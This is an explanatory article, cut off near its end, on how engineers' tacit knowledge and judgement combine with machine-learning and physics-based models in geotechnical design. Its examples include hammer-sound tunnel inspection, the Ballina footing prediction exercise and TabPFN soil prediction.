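# Combining engineers' judgement with machine-learning models in structural, construction and infrastructure decisions

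## What engineers know from experience, and where learned models meet it

Structural, geotechnical and construction engineers decide how to build, inspect and repair bridges, tunnels, dams, foundations and other works that have to stand for decades. They use measurements, design codes and calculation, as well as experience, much of which nobody has written down. Increasingly, they also use machine-learning models, fitted to past data, to estimate soil properties, find cracks in photographs or flag unusual vibrations in a bridge. They must decide how much weight to give their experience and the model's output at each stage, from choosing the first soil parameter to final sign-off.

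### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what a person can use in practice but cannot fully put into words or rules. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who started from the observation in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is a cyclist, who keeps her balance without being able to explain how and may even have an entirely wrong theory of it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A person attends to a whole, such as the ride, a face or a disease, while relying on many particulars that she does not attend to. If she turns her attention to the particulars, she performs worse. Similarly, medical students cannot use a textbook's list of symptoms to diagnose a disease until they have practised at the bedside. Polanyi's other examples include a physician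 who taps a patient's chest and interprets the sound and feel together, and a person using a probe, who feels the contact at its tip although the pressure is on his fingers.

Tunnel inspectors in Japan first look over a concrete lining for cracks and detachment, then strike any suspect area with a steel hammer and judge from the sound and feel whether a piece is likely to fall. Yasuda (2022), in *Hammering sound of concrete with defects and spalling risk*, reports that skilled inspectors also rest a palm on the concrete as they strike. The palm is most sensitive to vibrations around 250 Hz, where the ear is weak, so it can detect vibrations the ear misses. An inspector can use this technique without knowing why it works. Polanyi accepted that motion studies may identify the movements that make up a skill, but he pointed out that people had the skill before anyone could describe it, and that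 nobody acquires it just by learning the separate movements.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" covered too much, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* he divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could describe but has not, either because it is secret or because they did not realise the other person needed it. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and its practices. The first two can in principle be made explicit, but no one can now foresee how the third could be. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins insists that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner. His example is a master baker, much of whose work a machine can take over, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal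 and still be acceptable.

The knowledge used in the hammer test divides in much the same way. Knowing that a certain stretch of lining was once patched is relational knowledge, which a note in the file would record. The feel in the palm is somatic knowledge, which a vibration sensor can record. The inspector also draws on what the profession accepts as tolerable to judge how dull a sound has to be before a railway should close a line for repairs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts the dispute over whether a machine could ever hold this last kind of knowledge.

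Some of the skill can be taught quickly. Yamamoto, Furuki and Nakamura (2026), in *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Introductory Education Through Hammering Sound Inspection Practice*, ran a four-session course for university students with a smartphone application that made the sounds visible. Many students reported that they could hear differences, especially when the course combined site visits, classroom work and video. This evidence comes from a questionnaire about what the students thought they had learned, which did not test how many defects they could find.

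### Engineering judgement

Engineering judgement is the decision or estimate an engineer makes where data, codes and calculation do not settle the matter. Eckersley, in *Developing engineering intuition*, also places it where the knowledge base runs out, and complains that it gets little attention in training. Tacit knowledge contributes to judgement but is not the same thing, since an engineer may judge from reasons she can state in full.

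Engineers often use the term "engineering judgement" but struggle to define it. Clark, Dickerson and Toader (2025), in *Defining Engineering Judgment*, collected 14 conceptions from the literature and put them to a panel of 18 professionals over three rounds of anonymous questionnaires. On a five-point scale of relevance, the panel rated decision-making amid competing demands highest (4.88), followed closely by the application of knowledge or experience (4.82), and creativity lowest (3.00). The resulting preliminary definition includes knowledge, experience, context, critical thinking and lifelong learning, which is broad enough to cover most of an engineer's daily work. Sixteen of the 18 panellists were academics, so the definition reflects how teachers of engineering see judgement more than how a site engineer might.

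A few of the lower-ranked conceptions are more useful for work with models, because they show where judgement enters. Engineers use judgement to choose inputs, such as which soil strength to assume, which load case governs and what to leave out. They also use it to interpret data, when a borehole log or a vibration record has more than one plausible reading, and to check outputs. In a 1991 interview summarised in GeoPrac's *Ralph Peck on Engineering Judgement (Video)*, the American geotechnical engineer Ralph Peck called this last ability a "sense of proportion". An engineer who has it can see whether a calculated answer has the right order of magnitude. Peck also described engineers who solved the wrong problem because they had accepted an unrealistic limit on ground movement without asking where it came from. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught that mistake, because the error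 was in the inputs.

Rustell (2026), in *What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?*, describes an engineer reviewing an AI-generated design for a retaining wall. The calculations and code checks are in order, but she doubts the ground conditions because she remembers a similar site where an undocumented service trench had changed the drainage. She asks for more boreholes, which reveal trapped groundwater that the first investigation missed. Rustell, who runs an AI company, offers this as an illustration. It doesn't show how often such instincts are right, and cases where extra boreholes find nothing are less memorable.

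### Learned and physics-based models

A physics-based model is a calculation derived from mechanics, such as a finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves the equations of equilibrium across them. A learned model gets its behaviour from fitting data. Haywood-Alexander, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Discussing the Spectrum of Physics-Enhanced Machine Learning*, place the two at opposite ends of a range, from "white-box" models that rest wholly on known physics, through many mixtures, to "black-box" models that rest wholly on data. Structural health monitoring uses sensors on a structure to detect damage or track its condition. Physics-based methods in this field tie a measurement to something an engineer can interpret, such as a loss of stiffness, but they need heavy computation and are sensitive to the modeller's assumptions, according to Zhang and Liang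 (2025), in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure*. Learned methods avoid those assumptions but often fail when conditions change.

How they fail is easiest to see in a small experiment. When a building loads a layer of clay, water squeezes slowly out of the pores and the ground settles, fast at first and then ever more slowly. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, described this with the curve

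S(t) = S∞ (1 − e^(−αt)),

with a final settlement S∞ of 100 mm and a rate α of 0.5 per year. Kumar trained three small neural networks on 20 readings from the first two years. The networks differed only in their activation function, the fixed curve from which a network assembles its answer. All three fitted the readings to within about 2 or 3 mm. Kumar then extended the predictions to year ten, when the true settlement is 99.3 mm. The network built from straight-line segments (ReLU) carried on upwards and predicted about 290 mm. The two built from curves that flatten out (tanh and sigmoid) predicted 60 to 61 mm, which is roughly what the ground had already settled by the end of year two.

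An engineer could not have known from the two years of readings which network to distrust. Beyond the data, the predictions depended on the shape of the activation function, not on the mechanics of clay. The test favours the physics-based model because the settlement curve was the textbook equation. Real clay can depart from that equation, and then the physics-based model is wrong too. But an engineer can examine the equation's assumptions one by one, and knows before any calculation that settlement levels off.

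The range of validity of a learned model is the set of cases that resemble its training data closely enough for an engineer to rely on the model. The limits of this range are easy to see with one variable, such as time, but not with many. Kumar gives the example of a model that predicts liquefaction, the loss of strength in wet sand during an earthquake, from the strength of shaking, soil stiffness, groundwater depth and distance to a waterway. A new site may fall inside the training range on each variable and still have a combination of values unlike any in the training data.

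### Why data run short for both

Geotechnical engineers need judgement partly because every site is different. *Geotechnical "Facial Recognition" Challenge* (Phoon, Cai and Tang, 2025) compares sites to faces. Sites in one region share general features because they share a geological origin, but they differ in the details that matter for design. Engineers know this but cannot put a number on how different two sites are. Face-recognition software learns from complete photographs, whereas the data for a volume of ground are a scatter of test results, often incomplete and sometimes corrupted.

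Baecher (2023) argues in the *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* that sampling uncertainty depends on the number of samples and hardly at all on the fraction sampled. An American election poll works even though it reaches perhaps 1,000 of 100 million voters. He therefore rejects the common argument that site investigation is difficult because it samples only a tiny fraction of the ground. The difficulty is that the tests are few and engineers do not place them at random. They drill where they expect the worst soil or where the foundation will go, but ordinary statistical formulas assume random sampling. Neighbouring tests also partly repeat one another. Kumar gives 50 to 100 metres as the usual horizontal distance over which soil properties stay correlated, so ten soundings in one corner of a site count as far fewer than ten independent tests.

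Collapses are rare, so engineers seldom get the feedback that would teach them most. Milder feedback is slow. In the Japanese regime that Yasuda describes, an area of tunnel lining rated for follow-up should have another hammer test every two years and must have one every 10 or 20 years, depending on the importance of the line. And if an inspector orders a repair, nobody will ever find out whether the concrete would have fallen without it. An engineer can therefore practise for thirty years and see events prove her right or wrong only a handful of times.

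Learned models also lack examples of failure. Structures seldom fail in a way that anyone can measure or repeat, so monitoring records come overwhelmingly from healthy structures, as Zhang and Liang report. Engineers can instead train a model on normal behaviour and have it flag departures, but such a model usually gives little indication of what is damaged or where, and temperature or traffic can shift the readings as much as damage does. Haywood-Alexander and colleagues see this scarcity of damage data as the main difference from translation or object recognition, where deep learning had plenty of data to develop on.

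Accuracy is also a misleading measure of a model when failures are rare. Kumar imagines a database with 200 cases of liquefaction and 4,800 without. A classifier that always answers "no liquefaction" is right in 96% of cases but misses every failure. Recall, the share of actual failures that the model detects, is the measure to ask for, and here it is zero.

Site differences can inflate a score too. Suppose a developer has 200 soundings from five sites, trains a model on 160 picked at random and tests it on the other 40, and 92% of its predictions are correct. Most of the test soundings lie close to training soundings on the same site, so the 92% measures how well the model predicts conditions between soundings on sites in its training data. Kumar recommends holding out whole sites instead. An engineer about to use a model on a sixth site should ask whether the advertised accuracy came from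 randomly chosen soundings or from held-out sites.

### Scatter and bias

Engineers' judgements may vary from person to person (scatter) or all err in the same direction (shared bias). Hammer testing has both problems. Results vary between inspectors, as Tachida, Uchida and colleagues (2025) also note for road bridges in *Deep learning–based defect detection in reinforced concrete deck slabs of highway bridges*. The bias was harder to find. Yasuda used a laser to measure how defects in railway tunnels vibrate, choosing ones that inspectors had rated for follow-up. Most had a lowest frequency around 1,000 Hz, whereas in laboratory tests a piece about to drop under its own weight was expected to vibrate below 100 Hz. Many of the defects were apparently much further from falling than their rating implied.

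To find out why, Yasuda cast a concrete block with a built-in detachment and sawed away the remaining attachment in stages, recording vibration and sound after each. As the piece loosened, its natural frequencies dropped, but less and less of the low-frequency vibration passed into the air, and the ear hears low frequencies poorly. The sound therefore shows that a defect exists but gives little indication of how close the piece is to falling. The experiment tested only the acoustics of one specimen design, without inspectors. The mechanism explains why inspectors cannot grade the risk by ear. They presumably err towards caution because missing a loose piece above a railway could be dangerous.

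The two errors call for different remedies, as a line of arithmetic makes plain. Suppose n engineers estimate the same quantity, each with independent scatter of standard deviation σ around a shared bias b. The expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n.

If engineers share a bias of 10 and their estimates have a scatter of 20 (in any units), one engineer has a typical error of about 22. Averaging the estimates of sixteen engineers reduces the error to about 11, but no number of engineers will bring it below 10. Baecher draws the same distinction between bias and scatter for soil data. Random testing errors and local variation partly average out over a large volume of ground. The error from a faulty test method or conversion formula does not average out or appear in the scatter of the results, and it pushes every prediction based on them in the same direction.

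A learned model may remove the scatter in inspectors' judgements but keep their bias. It gives the same result for the same recording each time, which no group of inspectors will do. But a model trained on inspectors' risk ratings also learns their caution, and one given only airborne sound lacks the low frequencies that the inspectors could not hear. Tachida and colleagues trained networks on hammer sounds to classify defects in bridge decks, and the best reached high accuracy. Going by Yasuda's result, sound carries enough information for that task, but a model that graded the risk of falling would need a vibration sensor.

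### Bayes' theorem and the buried feature

Judgement and data can be put on one scale if the engineer states her judgement as a probability. To some this seems improper, since a buried channel is either there or not, and nothing about it is random. Baecher answers that most uncertainty about the ground is a lack of knowledge, and that a probability can express a degree of belief as well as a frequency. Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for changing the belief when data arrive:

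P(H | data) = P(data | H) × P(H) / P(data).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis H before the new data are considered. P(data | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if H is true. P(data) is the probability of seeing them whether or not H is true. The result, P(H | data), is the posterior.

Baecher's example is a geological feature that may lie undetected under a site. From the geology, or simply from experience, the engineer gives it a prior of 0.5. A geophysical survey has a 0.3 chance of finding such a feature if it exists, and it finds nothing. If the feature is there, the chance of finding nothing was 0.7; if it is absent, the chance was 1. So

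P(feature exists | nothing found) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 0.41.

By the theorem, a survey that finds nothing lowers the probability that something is there only from 0.50 to 0.41. A project manager who concludes from the survey that nothing is there is therefore making a serious mistake.

With a survey this weak, the answer still depends mostly on the prior. An engineer who began at 0.2 would end at 0.15, and one who began at 0.8 would end at 0.74, though both reasoned correctly from the same survey. If a survey with a 0.95 chance of finding the feature found nothing, they would end much closer together, at 0.01 and 0.17. Because poor data barely reduce disagreement between engineers, the quality of the prior matters most on the sites with the least testing. For the same reason, experts' overconfidence, which Baecher mentions, does the most harm on those sites.

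The posterior from one survey serves as the prior for the next. If a second survey with the same 0.3 chance of detection also finds nothing, the probability that the feature is present falls from 0.41 to 0.33, provided that the second survey's misses are independent of the first's. If the feature lies too deep for either instrument, the second result adds almost nothing. The same caution applies when a learned model analyses the first survey's records and also detects no feature. The model may catch something the engineer overlooked in the traces, but it cannot find what the instrument never registered, so its negative result should lower the probability much less than one from a new survey would.

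## Choosing soil and material parameters

The judgement that geotechnical engineers make most often is choosing a value for the strength or stiffness of ground that they know from only a handful of tests. Every later calculation depends on that value. Steel and concrete are manufactured to a specification, but engineers have to infer the properties of the ground from test readings, and competent engineers make different choices in doing so.

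### From a test reading to a design value

If a footing on soft clay is loaded faster than the clay can drain, the footing's capacity depends on the undrained shear strength, su, which is the shear stress the clay can carry before it drains.

To find su, an engineer must first decide which tests to trust. Stuyts (2024), in *Machine learning tools for the treatment of offshore site investigations*, describes one check for clay. Sampling disturbs the clay, so a laboratory puts the sample back under pressure and measures how much its void ratio (the volume of pores relative to solids) changes. A large change means a poor sample. Laboratories can sort clay samples into four quality classes, but engineers have not agreed on a scoring system for soil tests in general. Other faults are visible only to someone who knows how the crew ran the test. For example, offshore crews often push a cone into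 the seabed from the bottom of a borehole in strokes of a few metres. The resistance builds up again at the start of each stroke, so the first readings do not represent the soil. Someone who sees only the numbers could mistake these readings for soft layers.

Next comes the conversion. In a cone penetration test, a crew pushes an instrumented steel cone into the ground and records the resistance at its tip. The engineer takes the net resistance, qnet, which is the tip resistance less the pressure from the weight of the soil above, and divides it by a factor Nkt:

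su = qnet / Nkt.

*Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone) used a factor of 12.2 for the clay at Ballina, New South Wales, and obtained a strength of 11.2 kPa at a depth of 1.5 m, which corresponds to a net resistance of about 137 kPa. At that resistance, a factor of 10 would give a strength of 13.7 kPa, and a factor of 15 would give 9.1 kPa. An engineer without a local calibration has to take the factor from published experience with clays she considers similar.

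Other tests also need corrections. A shear vane is a set of blades that a crew pushes into the clay and twists until the clay fails. It tends to overestimate the strength of plastic clays, and an empirical correction based on embankments would reduce the Ballina vane strengths by about 20%. In a triaxial test, a laboratory loads a cylinder of clay inside a pressure cell, and the measured strength depends on whether the cylinder is shortening (compression) or lengthening (extension) when it fails.

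The engineer then draws a strength profile, usually a straight line through scattered points, since soft clay tends to get stronger with depth. At Ballina, the line through the triaxial compression tests starts at 10.5 kPa at the base of the footing and rises by 1.95 kPa per metre. The vane line starts at 14 kPa and rises by 0.8 kPa per metre, so it gives the higher strength just under the footing and the lower one from about 3 m further down. Choosing the vane line therefore raises the strength estimate for a small footing but lowers it for a wide embankment, which strains the clay to greater depth. The engineer also has to decide whether one low point on the plot is a weak seam or a bad test.

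Finally she picks a cautious design value, which for a strength is below her best estimate. How far below depends on the scatter, the number of tests and the volume of ground that would have to fail, since a small footing may sit on a single weak spot. This caution does little to correct an earlier error. If a poor conversion factor has doubled the estimated strength, taking 20% off still leaves it 60% too high.

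### The Ballina footing exercise

Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone tested how much these choices matter by giving many engineers the same data, all available on a public website, about a site at Ballina. The site has 12 to 22 m of soft clay under a thin crust. Researchers had investigated it far more thoroughly than an ordinary project would, with more than 15 boreholes, high-quality samples and several kinds of field test. The team cast two almost identical concrete footings there, each 1.8 m square, in pits 1.5 m deep. About a month later they loaded each one to failure with concrete blocks in roughly an hour. The capacity was 205 kN.

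Eighty-eight engineers from 13 countries submitted 50 predictions, of which 23 came from practitioners, 16 from academics and 11 from undergraduates. They used their usual calculation tools, and the exercise involved no machine-learning model.

| Quantity | Measured | Lowest prediction | Median | Mean | Highest prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity (kN) | 205 | 130 | 331 | 404 | 2,239 |
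| Settlement at 25% of capacity (mm) | 3 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 42 | 877 |
| Settlement at 50% of capacity (mm) | 6 | 0.1 | 25 | 84 | 1,256 |
| Settlement at capacity (mm) | 22 | 0.8 | 125 | 275 | 2,280 |

Only about 10% of the submissions came within 20% of the measured capacity, and 82% were too high. A few extreme predictions do not explain this, because the mean is still 337 kN without the two highest. The engineers' predictions were biased high as well as scattered, so a firm that used the median of all 50 (331 kN in the paper's text, 333 kN in its list of submissions) would have overestimated the capacity by more than 60%.

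Most of those who overshot by more than 100% had used a hand calculation of the form

Q = A(Nc su + q Nq).

Here A is the area of the footing, Nc is a factor that converts the strength of the clay into the pressure it can support, q is the pressure of any soil lying beside the footing at base level, and Nq is the factor for that pressure. The footing's area is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 m². The pit was wider than the footing and left a gap of 300 mm on each side, so no soil pressed down beside it and Nq is 0. With Nc = 6 and su = 10 kPa,

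Q = 3.24 × 6 × 10 ≈ 194 kN.

The most accurate participant used exactly these inputs and rounded up to 200 kN. The least accurate, at 2,239 kN, used the same formula, but the inputs were unclear from the submission.

Working backwards through the formula with the same factors gives a strength of about 10.5 kPa for the measured capacity, about 21 kPa for the mean prediction and about 115 kPa for the highest. None of the test types gave more than 14 kPa at the base of the footing. On the triaxial compression line, the clay does not reach 21 kPa until about 5 m below the base, nearly three footing widths down. Some of the excess had other causes. Modelling the pit wall as touching the footing could raise the computed capacity by up to about 50%, but over half the predictions were more than 50% too high.

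Engineers divide a footing's predicted capacity by a safety factor, commonly about 3 for a shallow footing, to get the allowable load. Doherty and colleagues did not do this calculation, but their list of submissions provides the predictions needed for it. Three of the 50 allowable loads exceed the measured capacity, so footings carrying those loads would have failed. Two more are 200 kN, which leaves almost no margin. With a factor of 2, 17 of the 50 would have failed. An engineer who predicted the mean would have believed she had a factor of 3 when the real factor was about 1.5, and that margin also has to cover unexpected loads and poor workmanship. The lowest prediction would have led to a real factor of 4.7 and a needlessly expensive footing. The calculation is somewhat harsh on the participants, who were asked for a prediction and had no reason to use a cautious strength.

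The settlement predictions were worse in relative terms. At half the failure load, 88% were too high, and 36% were more than six times the measured value. The comparison is not quite fair, because participants calculated settlement at a percentage of their own predicted capacity, so anyone who overestimated the capacity also used too large a load. The errors look milder in millimetres. At a quarter of the failure load, about 65% of participants came within 10 mm of the measured settlement, which would be accurate enough for many structures. Overestimating settlement also errs on the safe side, unlike overestimating capacity.

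No method was clearly more accurate than the others. Four of the 17 participants who overshot the capacity by more than 100% had used finite-element analysis, but so had several of the more accurate ones. One of the four modelled fast loading with strength parameters meant for drained soil. The same choice contributed to the overestimated clay strength at Nicoll Highway in Singapore, but another participant at Ballina also made it and predicted the capacity to within 15%. Accuracy did not depend strongly on whether the predictor was a practitioner, an academic or a student. This suggests that a job title does not guarantee a good choice of su, but it is only weak evidence that experience is useless, because there were just 11 student entries and no comparison by years of practice or familiarity with soft clay.

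### Simple models fed with the same data

Doherty and colleagues say that poor data cannot be the explanation. They fitted a straight line to the strengths from each type of test and used it in a simple finite-element model, in which the clay deforms elastically until it reaches its strength and then yields.

| Test | su at footing base (kPa) | Increase per metre (kPa) | Computed capacity (kN) | Error |
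| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triaxial compression | 10.5 | 1.95 | 207 | +1% |
| Triaxial extension | 8 | 1.2 | 152 | −26% |
| Shear vane, uncorrected | 14 | 0.8 | 274 | +33% |
| Self-boring pressuremeter | 10 | 1.3 | 194 | −5% |
| Cone | 11.2 | 2.4 | 221 | +7% |
| Ball penetrometer | 10 | 0.8 | 195 | −5% |

Four of the six come within about 7%, and an engineer who knew the usual biases of vane and extension tests would have expected the direction of the other two errors. To calculate settlement, the team derived the clay's stiffness in four ways. The calculated settlements at half the failure load ranged from 6.1 to 9.7 mm, compared with a measured 6 mm.

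The analysts already knew how the footing had performed, which may have influenced their choice of parameters. Participants did not have the ball penetrometer data, and the cone factor of 12.2 comes from a 2017 paper, published after the call for predictions. Someone who knows that the footing failed at 205 kN will also find it easier to remember the gap beside it. Hindsight matters most for the settlements, where measuring stiffness early in the triaxial test gave an error of 2% and measuring it halfway through gave 61%. An engineer making a prediction has to choose between the two before she knows the settlement.

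Hindsight cannot explain most of the difference in capacity, though. The worst choice of test in the table gives 274 kN, and 38 of the 50 submissions were higher. An engineer who trusted the uncorrected vane and also overlooked the gap would have arrived at about 410 kN, and a third of the submissions were higher than even that.

Another Ballina experiment shows how predictions can improve once the outcome is known. Engineers call a prediction Class A if they make it before the event and Class C if they make it afterwards. *Predicted and measured behaviour of an embankment on PVD-improved Ballina clay* (2018) reports both for a trial embankment over vertical drains. The Class A predictions partly disagreed with the measured settlement and the rate at which water pressure fell. The team then reassessed the stresses in the clay and chose parameters to suit, and the resulting Class C predictions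 agreed better. The team regards this as a sign that its procedure has promise, though only a Class A prediction of another embankment could confirm that.

The centre ran these trials because many of the design-stage settlement predictions for the embankments of the nearby highway bypass had proved inaccurate, as Kelly recounts in *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*. The builders overcame the errors, at a cost, by measuring the ground during construction and adjusting the work. Builders have no such opportunity when a footing is loaded in an hour.

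### The offshore conductor exercise

*Evaluating Uncertainty Associated with Engineering Judgement in Predicting the Lateral Response* (2022) reports a later exercise that removed much of the uncertainty about the ground. It concerned conductors, the outer steel pipes of offshore wells, which behave in the seabed like long flexible piles as waves and currents push them from side to side. A team at the University of Western Australia built a model conductor about 14 mm wide and spun it in a centrifuge at 80 times gravity, so that it behaved like a pipe 1.1 m wide. They prepared a uniform bed of silt from slurry and gave participants its strength profile and laboratory results. Twenty-four individuals or teams, mostly from industry, submitted 29 predictions of the load needed to push the pipe sideways.

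About 70% of them overestimated the load in the simple one-way push, with a median up to 22% too high. The scatter was smallest at a displacement of 0.4 pipe diameters, where the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.20 after the organisers removed outliers. The same outlier rule gives about 0.38 for the Ballina capacities, so the scatter was roughly half as large where everyone worked from one interpreted strength profile in uniform soil. The shared profile can't be credited with the whole improvement because the two problems differ in many other ways. Under small repeated movements, the scatter was nearly as large as at Ballina. The organisers think real projects, with natural ground and less shared interpretation, would produce more scatter than their test did.

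Some of the error came from a correction that seemed reasonable. Clay and silt resist more when sheared quickly, and the model pipe moved fast, so about a quarter of the participants allowed for loading rate, mostly by increasing the soil's resistance. Among the predictions that used the most common methods, all those known to include this correction were well above the measurements. When the organisers ran their own calculations with the strength raised by 49% for rate, the load at a displacement of one diameter was 40% too high. Without the correction, it was within 5% of the measured load. They caution that other factors may have contributed, and they, too, made these calculations after the result was known. At the small displacements that matter most for fatigue, however, the uncorrected calculation was too soft.

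The case also shows that no single soil stiffness is a cautious choice for the whole conductor. An engineer who assumes soil that is too stiff will overestimate bending in the upper part, which is safe but expensive, and may underestimate it lower down, where there may be a joint.

Most participants used soil springs, which relate the sideways resistance at each depth to the displacement there, and on average these did better than finite-element or finite-difference models. Stuyts notes that one such method, the American Petroleum Institute's widely used method for sideways-loaded piles, was based on just four model piles. More contests have followed, including one on sideways-loaded piles. *GEOLAB blind prediction contest* (2025) describes the winning team's methods. The best and worst entries at Ballina used the same formula, so it is hard to judge a winner's method unless the same team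 wins again or others succeed with it.

### Parameters from learned models

Doherty and colleagues trace the problem to the manual step in which engineers use judgement to turn test data into inputs for the calculation. They would like models to take the test data directly, and cite a program for sideways-loaded piles that reads a cone penetration test record, identifies sand, silt or clay, and assigns the soil springs itself. The user only has to decide whether the cone data suit the task. Such a program need not involve machine learning.

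Kok-Kwang Phoon, who compared recognising sites to recognising faces, has promoted a broader programme of data-driven site characterisation. In a report on a 2021 meeting in the bulletin of the International Society for Soil Mechanics and Geotechnical Engineering, he defines this as any method that "relies solely on measured data", whether from the current project, earlier work nearby or anywhere else. Phoon sets out three problems: the patchy records from any one site, which he calls "ugly data"; site recognition, or working out which records in a database of other sites are relevant to the new one; and finding the soil layers. Practitioners at the meeting gave more practical reasons for not adopting these methods, including a lack of training, unproven value and deadlines.

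*Tabular foundation model for GEOAI benchmark problems BM/AirportSoilProperties/2/2025* (Saito, Otake and Wu, 2025) tests a learned model called TabPFN on a site recognition benchmark. TabPFN's developers trained it once, on millions of artificial tables unrelated to soil. An engineer gives it a table of known cases and the rows she wants filled in, and it returns a range of likely values for each row without further training. The task in the benchmark was to predict undrained shear strength (su) down five boreholes. The known cases came from a database of 67,760 records on soft clay at an offshore airport in Japan, from smaller selections of that database, or from a global clay database.

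TabPFN's errors were on average roughly 20 to 30% lower than those of a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines a prior drawn from the database with the site's own tests. This is a demanding comparison because specialists had built the Bayesian model for this purpose. Selections of local records often gave better predictions than the global database, so the engineer still uses her knowledge of geology to choose which records to supply. With the smaller local selection, a borehole took under a minute on a laptop processor, so she can try several databases and see how much the predicted strength depends on that choice.

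At the airport, however, the model received the strengths already measured in each target borehole and predicted only the missing ones, which is much easier than predicting strength on a site with no measurements. It also learned strengths from one kind of test, unconfined compression, in which a laboratory crushes a cylinder of clay without surrounding pressure. It can predict the result of that test, but that result may not be the right strength for a footing. At Ballina, the choice of test changed the computed capacity from 152 to 274 kN.

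In *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN*, Saito, Campos Montero and colleagues (2026) used two sites in the Netherlands to test whether TabPFN could take six cone tests along a line and predict what the other cones on that line had recorded. They predicted a soil behaviour type index, which is calculated from cone readings and is low in sand and high in clay, and repeated the trial with 1,000 random selections of six cones on each of four lines. TabPFN's average error was 0.28 on both sites. Copying the value from the nearest known point gave 0.35 on one site and 0.33 on the other, and kriging, the standard statistical method of interpolation, gave 0.32 and 0.30. TabPFN was the most accurate on average, though its lead over kriging was modest.

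The same team then tried to improve TabPFN by training it further on 16,000 artificial soil sections. Its error fell by 22% on other artificial sections but rose by 7% and 9% on the real sites, so testing only on artificial sections would have made the extra training look successful. It is also unclear how reliable the model's prediction ranges are on real ground. On artificial sections, its 90% ranges contained the true value 89% of the time, but nobody has yet checked them against field cone data.

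Language models can also supply parameters or draw the ground layers. The survey *Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (2025) describes a group that gave a language model a few worked examples and had it draw ground sections from a small number of boreholes. The sections closely matched those drawn by experts, but experts can also be wrong about the ground, and at Ballina their shared error was the larger part of the problem. *GeoMCP* (2026) proposes that a language model choose the calculation and supply the inputs while fixed, readable code does the arithmetic. Its developers were responding to an earlier evaluation in which language models working alone got fewer than 30% of geotechnical problems right, though that figure predates current models. Their design prevents slips in the formula but not poor inputs. If the language model supplies su = 21 kPa,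 correct code will still give about 400 kN, and the best and worst entries at Ballina differed in their inputs rather than their formula.

### Decisions left to the engineer

A machine-learning model treats all its input data as equally reliable unless someone specifies otherwise. Stuyts describes offshore datasets that mix strength measurements from quick hand-held tools with those from careful laboratory tests, and suggests methods that weight the two differently. Someone has to choose the weights, often without the necessary information. *Evaluation structures for machine learning models in geotechnical engineering* (2024) reports that an analyst who opens a compiled database usually finds a single value for each property and little about how it was obtained. When a team of experts graded the load tests in one database of instrumented piles, no pile received a perfect score. An engineer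 who has visited the drilling rig or read the laboratory sheets can reject a result that looks normal in a table.

The engineer also has to decide which layer governs the design. The average errors in the Dutch test weight every depth equally, but a footing like the one at Ballina depends mostly on the first couple of metres beneath it, and a slope may slide on a seam a few centimetres thick. TabPFN's predictions were smoother than the real ground. In the profiles shown, they captured the broad layers but flattened several of the peaks and troughs within them. This barely changes the average error, but a missing trough may be the weak layer that governs the design. The index also describes soil type, not strength, so an engineer who accepts the predicted section still has to make the conversion to strength, settle the profile and choose a cautious value.

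It can also be hard to tell whether a site resembles those in the database, because some of the relevant properties are not recorded. *Evaluation structures for machine learning models in geotechnical engineering* gives the example of water leaking into a tunnel, which depends on the stress in the rock and its permeability. Both are hard to measure, so a model may omit them, and the paper attributes engineers' reluctance to use such models partly to these omissions. *TabPFN Extensions for Interpretable Geotechnical Modelling* (2026) also lists, among the unsolved problems, the need for predictions that engineers can interpret.

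If the relevant property is in the data, an engineer can check whether the site resembles the training data before using the model. The Dutch team did this after the extra training had failed. The average soil type along all four lines was well within the range of the artificial sections. But neighbouring cones on the real sites differed from each other two to four times as much as was typical in the artificial ground, and more than in 99.9% of the artificial sections. The team does not claim that this caused the failure. An engineer could have made the comparison before the training began, because it needed only the cone records from the site.

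## Asking engineers for probabilities

An engineer who settles on a strength of 10 kPa for a soft clay leaves no record of how unsure she was. She may have thought anything from 9 to 12 kPa plausible, or anything from 5 to 20 kPa. Combining her judgement with data in a model requires that range as well as the estimate. It can be obtained through elicitation, a structured interview that turns an expert's beliefs into a probability distribution, which can then serve as a prior.

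### Words and numbers

Engineers long preferred to describe risk in words, which can mislead. Arthur Casagrande, a founder of soil mechanics, wrote of "grave risk" and "great uncertainties", as Baecher recalls in the *2021 Terzaghi Lecture*. Baecher also describes a risk study of the Panama Canal in which the canal authority's specialists ranked hundreds of threats. On their scale, "likely" meant a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and "very unlikely" meant less than 0.001. A landslide with a 3% chance therefore counted as "likely", though few people would guess such a low probability from the word alone.

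"Minimum" and "maximum" sound more exact but have the same problem, as a 1974 experiment north of Boston showed. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked seven acknowledged experts to predict how much added fill would make an existing embankment fail, then piled on fill until it did. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian (2007) gives the numbers in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*. Each expert gave a best estimate and a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer.

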